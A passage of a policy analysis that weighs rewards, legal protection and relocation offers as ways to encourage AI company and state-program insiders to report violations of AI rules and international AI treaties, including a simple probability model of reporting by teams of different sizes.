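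A reward set as a share of the sanction is worth little if sanctions are small. SB 53 caps most penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would bring an insider only $300,000, a fraction of what Kokotajlo risked. The EU pays no rewards, but it can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, a reward of 10 percent of the maximum fine would be $30 million.

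In 2025, US senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a narrower program that would pay people who report the smuggling of advanced AI chips in breach of export controls. It is easier to prove such a violation than to prove that a model is dangerous, because the violation depends on whether the chips went to a forbidden buyer.

No official counts of reports from AI insiders are available yet. The Commission's page on its tool doesn't include any. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymized figures every year from 2027, which should provide the first regular count.

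### Insiders in state programs

Much less is publicly known about people who develop AI for governments. The general rules on secrecy show what they would risk by talking, but not how often officials enforce those rules against AI researchers.

Under China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, people whose posts give them access to state secrets need approval to travel abroad, and restrictions continue for a time after they leave the post. In 2023, the legislature extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data that concern national security, even if they aren't formally secret. Much AI research could fit that description.

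Chinese courts can impose the death penalty in the gravest cases of passing secrets abroad. In March 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced that a court had sentenced a former engineer at a research institute to death for selling secrets to foreign agencies. The ministry also rewards citizens who report suspected spies, with 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) or more for the most valuable information. An insider therefore also has to worry that colleagues might be paid to inform.

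Some restrictions apply to people at private companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Those who did go were told to report their plans beforehand and, after returning, whom they had met. The following month, The Information reported that the owner of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was holding some employees' passports. These accounts rely on unnamed sources and don't show how many people the restrictions affect.

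The United States also monitors people with security clearances. Since 2017, they have had to report personal trips abroad in advance and get approval. Agencies monitor activity on classified networks and run continuous automated checks of criminal and financial records. Leaking defense information can bring up to ten years in prison per offense, and defendants can't argue that the public deserved to know. Reality Winner, a contractor who leaked a single intelligence report in 2017, was sentenced to more than five years. Four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and the authorities identified two of them, including Winner, against their wishes.

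American state insiders can lawfully take classified concerns to an inspector general or, under certain procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress. Chinese insiders can complain to their superiors or the Communist Party's discipline authorities, but China has no independent legislature or court that could take up a complaint about a program the leadership wants.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. Intelligence agency staff are a major exception. They fall outside the main federal whistleblower law, and the separate rules that protect them rely mostly on officials inside the government instead of the courts.

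The distinction between company and government insiders is also becoming less clear. According to AIWI, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from a $200 million contract, and some of the company's engineers raised concerns internally. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an engineer who feared a lawful military use of a model could not rely on that part of the law.

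### International agreements and relocation

If countries agreed to limit AI development, each would have a reason to cheat while the others held back. Beri and Baker argue that an international whistleblower program could discourage cheating by making discovery more likely. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, had earlier proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should give every citizen the right and duty to report violations.

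Such a right does little to help someone whose own government is cheating. Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for insiders who receive threats of violence, and they suggest granting foreign insiders an S visa, which the United States gives to informants. They don't explain how an insider would get out of a country that controls who leaves.

The S visa also fits treaty violations badly. It is for people with information about crime or terrorism, and a foreign government that trained a forbidden model might have committed no crime under American law. A law enforcement agency has to request the visa for the insider, and the law allows no more than 250 informants a year.

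A 1949 law may fit better. It lets the United States admit up to 100 people a year, including relatives, if their entry serves national security or intelligence. The government doesn't publish whom it admits under this law, and insiders have no right to be admitted.

Congress can also pass a law to help a single insider. In 1997 Christoph Meili, a guard at the Union Bank of Switzerland, rescued Nazi-era records that the bank was about to shred. He was one of four people in Beri and Baker's sample who received death threats. He fled to the United States with his family, and Congress passed a law giving all four members of the family permanent residence.

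## What the evidence predicts for an offer of relocation, and where the analogy fails

Christoph Meili needed a new country because people had threatened to kill him. Most AI company insiders have more reason to fear for their careers than for their lives, and moving abroad would not protect their careers. But for a scientist in a secret state program who risks prison or execution, a safe country could matter more than any amount of money.

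The table shows how relocation would affect each part of the retaliation loss for three hypothetical people: a citizen who works for an AI company in a country with reliable courts, a foreign colleague whose right to stay depends on the job, and a state scientist whose family cannot leave.

| Loss | Citizen | Foreign employee | State scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and career | Remains | Remains | Remains |
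| Company shares | Remains | Remains | Usually none |
| Friends and colleagues | Grows | Grows | Grows |
| Right to live in the country | Not at risk | Removed, if the offer includes residence | Replaced by a right to live elsewhere |
| Lawsuits and prosecution | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Removed while abroad |
| Harm to relatives | Rarely at risk | Rarely at risk | Remains if they stay behind |

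Each prediction below is well supported, weakly supported or a guess. A well-supported prediction rests on natural experiments or several kinds of evidence. A weakly supported one rests on a few cases, or on evidence about people in a quite different position. A guess rests on reasoning alone.

### A citizen at an AI company

Suppose a safety engineer in San Francisco puts the total loss from reporting at 10. Career and shares make up 8 of this, colleagues' anger 1 and physical danger 1. Relocation would remove the danger but add a loss of 3 from leaving home and friends. Accepting the offer would raise the total to 12, so the engineer ignores it.

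Employees who file qui tam suits rarely seem to need to move. Among the 89 whose careers Dey and colleagues traced, 16 percent took their next job in another state, while 35 percent changed industry. About eight years after the suit, 42 percent worked in a different industry. Changing industry could mean a steep fall in pay for someone trained to build large AI models.

Moving away wouldn't repair an insider's reputation either. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker collected, at least 14 people feared losing social standing, one more than feared retaliation. But four people received death threats, three of whom worked for private companies, which is a good reason to keep relocation available for emergencies.

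Good evidence suggests that relocation would leave most of a citizen's loss in place, but the evidence that few citizens would come forward as a result is weak. The closest comparison is the small number of innocent witnesses in Italy's program, though they are hiding from the Mafia.

Money should do more, since there is good evidence that larger rewards bring more employees forward, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that a better income after dismissal does too. Any estimate of how much an AI engineer would need is a guess. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But Dey and colleagues found that financial losses fell mainly on rank-and-file employees, so a sought-after researcher may recover faster than the average insider.

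Legal protection could matter as much as money when a danger is legal, because many existing protections don't cover reports of it. Protecting these reports would probably bring some citizens forward. This is a guess, because most research on reporting concerns conduct that is already illegal.

### A foreign employee

The foreign colleague could lose the same career and shares, and may also have to leave the country. Two studies of immigrants suggest that fear of deportation keeps many people silent.

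A 1986 amnesty gave legal status to about 2.7 million people who had been living in the United States without permission. In *Silence of the Innocents*, Comino, Mastrobuoni and Nicolò (2020) used surveys of crime victims to test whether these people became more willing to go to the police. The surveys didn't record legal status, but most amnesty applicants were Hispanic, so the researchers compared Hispanic victims with others before and after the amnesty and adjusted for the share of Hispanics who had applied. They estimate that applicants' reporting rate rose from 17 to 37 percent, close to the 39 percent rate among non-Hispanic victims.

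Stricter enforcement had the opposite effect. Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, studied Secure Communities, a program of local immigration enforcement. When counties took part, safety regulators received substantially fewer complaints about workplaces with Hispanic workers. Injuries at those workplaces rose, most likely because employers took less care when workers were less willing to complain.

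An AI engineer on a work visa is in a stronger position than the people in either study, because the engineer lives in the country legally and may find a good job in their home country or in London. But an engineer who has waited years for permanent residence and has children in local schools still has a lot to lose. There is good evidence that secure status makes immigrants in general more willing to report, but only weak evidence that this holds for well-paid AI staff, and any figure for the size of the effect would be a guess.

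Permission to stay would help this employee more than relocation to a third country. A draft treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than people, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require countries to prevent retaliation against insiders, including visa cancellation. That may not be enough, because a dismissed employee can lose the right to stay when the job ends, even if no official cancels the visa. Letting the employee stay and work while an authority examines the report would be more useful.

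Such a rule would tempt engineers who expected to lose their jobs anyway to invent violations, as employees did in the Hamburg experiment. A government could let anyone who reports specific details that it can check stay for a few months, and grant permanent residence only once it has confirmed the violation.

### A state scientist

Relocation would spare a state scientist the largest losses, prison and possibly execution, if the scientist can leave the country. The state can still punish relatives who stay behind, so an offer to the scientist alone leaves that risk in place and adds permanent separation from the family. An offer to the whole family would remove nearly all of these losses, but only if every member can leave.

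There is weak evidence that an offer to relocate only the scientist would persuade few people with close families, and that including the family would persuade more. Ken Alibek refused to leave the Soviet biological weapons program without his family, and the Mafia has murdered the relatives of Italians who collaborated with the authorities. Some insiders would go anyway, as Vladimir Pasechnik and Grigory Rodchenkov did when they left their wives and children behind. We can only guess how many more would leave with a better offer.

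Under the draft treaty, countries would offer asylum to insiders and their families, issue them safe-conduct papers and arrange secure transit. A government secretly breaking the treaty is unlikely to honor the papers of someone about to expose it. Those who escaped might also lack a clear legal right to stay. The notes to the draft suggest that the 1951 Refugee Convention may need a supplement before it covers people who face persecution for exposing AI violations.

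Money would probably add little for people who can't get out. Arrivals from North Korea rose in the years after South Korea cut its basic payment to them, which weakly supports this. It's a fairly safe guess that a legal right to report would add even less, because the courts belong to the state that the scientist accuses.

A way to report without relocating might bring the most insiders forward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that each country regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the other side, where they can talk in private. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something. A secret program would not send its staff, but inspectors who knew a country's leading researchers might notice when several stopped coming. It is unclear whether a frightened scientist would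 feel safe talking there.

### How many people know

What matters most to a government is whether anybody reports. If n people know of a violation, and each independently reports it with probability p, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| People who know | Each reports with probability 1% | Each reports with probability 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% |
| 85 | 57% | 82% |
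| 287 | 94% | Over 99% |

The last two rows use real numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors. It counts 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centers, but many of the people listed would not know if their employer had lied about a model.

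If each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting, an offer that doubles that chance makes it about 25 percentage points more likely that at least one person in a group of 50 reports. The increase is only about 5 points in a group of five, where silence is likely either way, and in a group of 287, where somebody would probably have reported anyway. To match the chance of a report from 50 people without the offer, five people would each need an almost 10 percent chance of reporting.

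Violators can therefore protect themselves by keeping the group small, and AI is making this easier. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. He also cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight advanced chips, about one server's worth, to come up with around half of the new techniques behind two well-known models. A few people could do that kind of research unnoticed. A large training run is harder to hide because somebody has to supply the chips and electricity.

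One possible remedy is to require developers to train AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. People could remove that training, but they would know of the violation and could report it themselves.

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently of the others, which is doubtful. People may stay quiet because they expect a colleague to speak. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) found in a laboratory experiment that close to 60 percent of insiders reported when no one else could. When a second insider could also report, and neither had anything to gain by it, the share fell to 20 percent. If two such insiders decide separately, the chance of at least one report is 36 percent, which is lower than with a single insider. The share did not fall in this way when insiders stood to gain from reporting, which suggests that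 personal benefits are most useful when several people know.

Colleagues also share bosses, rumors and opinions. Suppose a team of 50 has a one-in-ten chance of turning against its project, and each member is 10 percent likely to report if that happens and certain not to otherwise. Each person's overall probability is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one report is about 10 percent, compared with 39 percent if they decided independently. An offer of relocation would fail with all 50 at once if the whole team distrusted it. But if the team does turn against the project, several people are likely to report, and investigators can compare their accounts.

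### No sentence to waive and no money to share

Italy's collaborators had long sentences to avoid, but most AI insiders have committed no crime, so leniency gives them no reason to come forward. That could change under a treaty. Scher expects that countries would make the research it forbids a crime, possibly with prison terms, and anyone who had taken part could then be offered a shorter sentence for coming forward.

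Leniency would also make researchers cheaper to recruit, as it does soldiers in the Mafia model. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The people who carried on would be those who cared least about the law, and they would probably be the least likely to report. Until a ban exists, Italy's numbers are too high an estimate of what relocation alone could achieve in AI.

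Rewards have a similar problem. Scher calls the SEC program a direct model for reports of secret AI projects, but a state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine that could fund an insider's reward. The best solution is a fixed reward that the treaty's members fund in advance. This needn't be expensive if only confirmed violations qualify. Ten rewards of $20 million each would total less than the SEC awarded to whistleblowers in fiscal 2024.

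The political objection to payment is harder to answer. The draft treaty includes no payments, and its notes warn that governments might see payments as inducements for citizens to defect. Asylum could raise the same suspicion, but less strongly, because it mainly replaces safety the insider has lost.

### Disputed breaches and small teams

Experts may disagree about whether an AI project breaks a rule, whereas a hospital bill for treatment nobody received is plainly false. The draft treaty would restrict research that materially advances toward superintelligence, and a technical body would define which research that covers and could later change the definition. A researcher might honestly report a project that the body then allows. The draft protects people who provide credible information in good faith, but an insider can't be sure how officials will interpret those words.

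Officials can reduce this risk by asking insiders for facts instead of judgments. During the proposed visits, employees could see what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. A technician who knows a building holds 5,000 chips can contradict a declaration of 1,000 without having an opinion on what the chips are for. Beri and Baker also recommend an advisory body to help insiders decide whether they have reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. These remedies work well for hidden chips and undeclared training runs but less well for research, where the parties may agree on the facts and still dispute whether the rules forbid the research.

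A small team also makes the source easy to identify. If only five people knew, the violator has a one-in-five chance of guessing right, and a ruthless violator could punish all five. Visits of equal length do little to hide the source, because the accusation suggests that someone in the group reported. Inspectors could hide the reason for their visit by inspecting other sites as well, much as Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend. But the draft treaty would allow only 20 such inspections a year in each country, and decoys would use them up.

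Inspectors can also look for witnesses outside the core team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists construction workers, chip and energy suppliers, security guards, and finance and legal staff among those who might know about an undeclared data center. If only the core team could have known, the government should move the source before the inspectors arrive. Anonymity protects insiders less on smaller teams, so relocation is more valuable to them.

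### States that retaliate and rivals that lie

An AI company can ruin an engineer's career, but a state may try to kill a defector abroad, as the poisoning of Sergei Skripal showed. Relocation can still be worthwhile if it reduces the danger without ending it. Pasechnik lived in Britain for 12 years, and Alibek published a book under his own name seven years after he left Russia. But we can't estimate the risk from two survivors, and an insider would want to know how long the protection lasts.

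Under the draft treaty, mistreating an insider is itself a violation, but that is a weak deterrent for a state already hiding a much more serious one. The draft could also endanger insiders, because it requires the treaty's technical body to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A separate clause protects insiders' identities, but the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. A scientist from either country would be safer reporting directly to another government, which the draft also allows.

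A rival state might also send false insiders to waste inspections, discredit the program or create a pretext for an attack. The draft treaty allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI facilities when they have credible evidence of a forbidden project. After Curveball, nobody should treat one person's word as credible evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests rewarding insiders only when someone can independently confirm what they say, and governments should be at least as strict before using force. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but they would struggle to disprove a claim that five people are running a forbidden project on a single server.

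Suspicion of planted sources also hurts honest insiders. After the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko defected in 1964, the CIA suspected that Moscow had sent him and imprisoned him for more than three years before accepting that he was genuine. Insiders who hear of such cases may prefer to stay at home. The temporary protection that Vanunu lacked would reassure them too.

Insiders also have to worry that the channel is a trap. Scher suggests that police could pose as recruiters for secret AI projects to catch researchers willing to join. A state could similarly pose as a foreign government to catch employees willing to talk. Meeting in person at an embassy or an inspectors' building is harder to fake than a website, but easier to watch.

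### A program without a record

A new program has no former participants who can say that the government kept its word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs with asylum guarantees as highly feasible within a year. The legal arrangements may be feasible that soon, but trust is likely to take longer. Even the SEC program, which offered money and didn't require anyone to emigrate, took six years to increase its yearly tips by three-quarters. Heese and Leonelli note that regulators increasingly use press releases to publicize their programs. A relocation program can advertise its terms this way, but it can't safely identify the people it has protected.

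Governments could make the offer more credible by having an agency with a record of relocating witnesses, such as the US Marshals Service, run the program. They could also write the offer into law. In 1992 Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act, which provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet and Baltic states who had expertise in weapons or other high technology. Those scientists didn't have to expose anything, but the law shows that a legislature can reserve places for a group of foreign experts before any of them apply.

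A law may still not persuade someone whose children are at risk. Moving the family before asking for the full story would be more convincing, though this is a guess, supported only by Alibek's insistence on leaving with his family. Housing a few families whose information turns out to be useless would be a small loss compared with missing a violation of this size.

### When one report is enough

Most of these objections are less serious for an AI program because it may need far fewer reports than the SEC does. The SEC needs thousands of tips because there are many frauds, and exposing one does little about the rest. There might be only a few secret AI projects in the world, and a single verified report could expose the most dangerous of them, so a program that relocated two people in ten years could be a great success. Scher puts whistleblower channels first among eight ways of dealing with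 covert projects.

The authority still has to verify the report. In the team of 50 whose members are each 2 percent likely to report, the probability of at least one confirmed report falls from 64 to 39 percent if the authority can confirm only half of true reports and each has the same independent chance of being confirmed. That drop would cancel the entire benefit of an offer that had doubled insiders' willingness to report.

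Politics could also keep a good report from leading to an inspection. Under the draft treaty, a country must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, but the council has to agree by consensus. If the accused government has a seat, it can block the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets its members demand a short-notice inspection that the other country may not refuse, but according to Scher, no country has ever used this right. Insiders who doubt that inspectors will come have little reason to leave their country, however generous the relocation offer.
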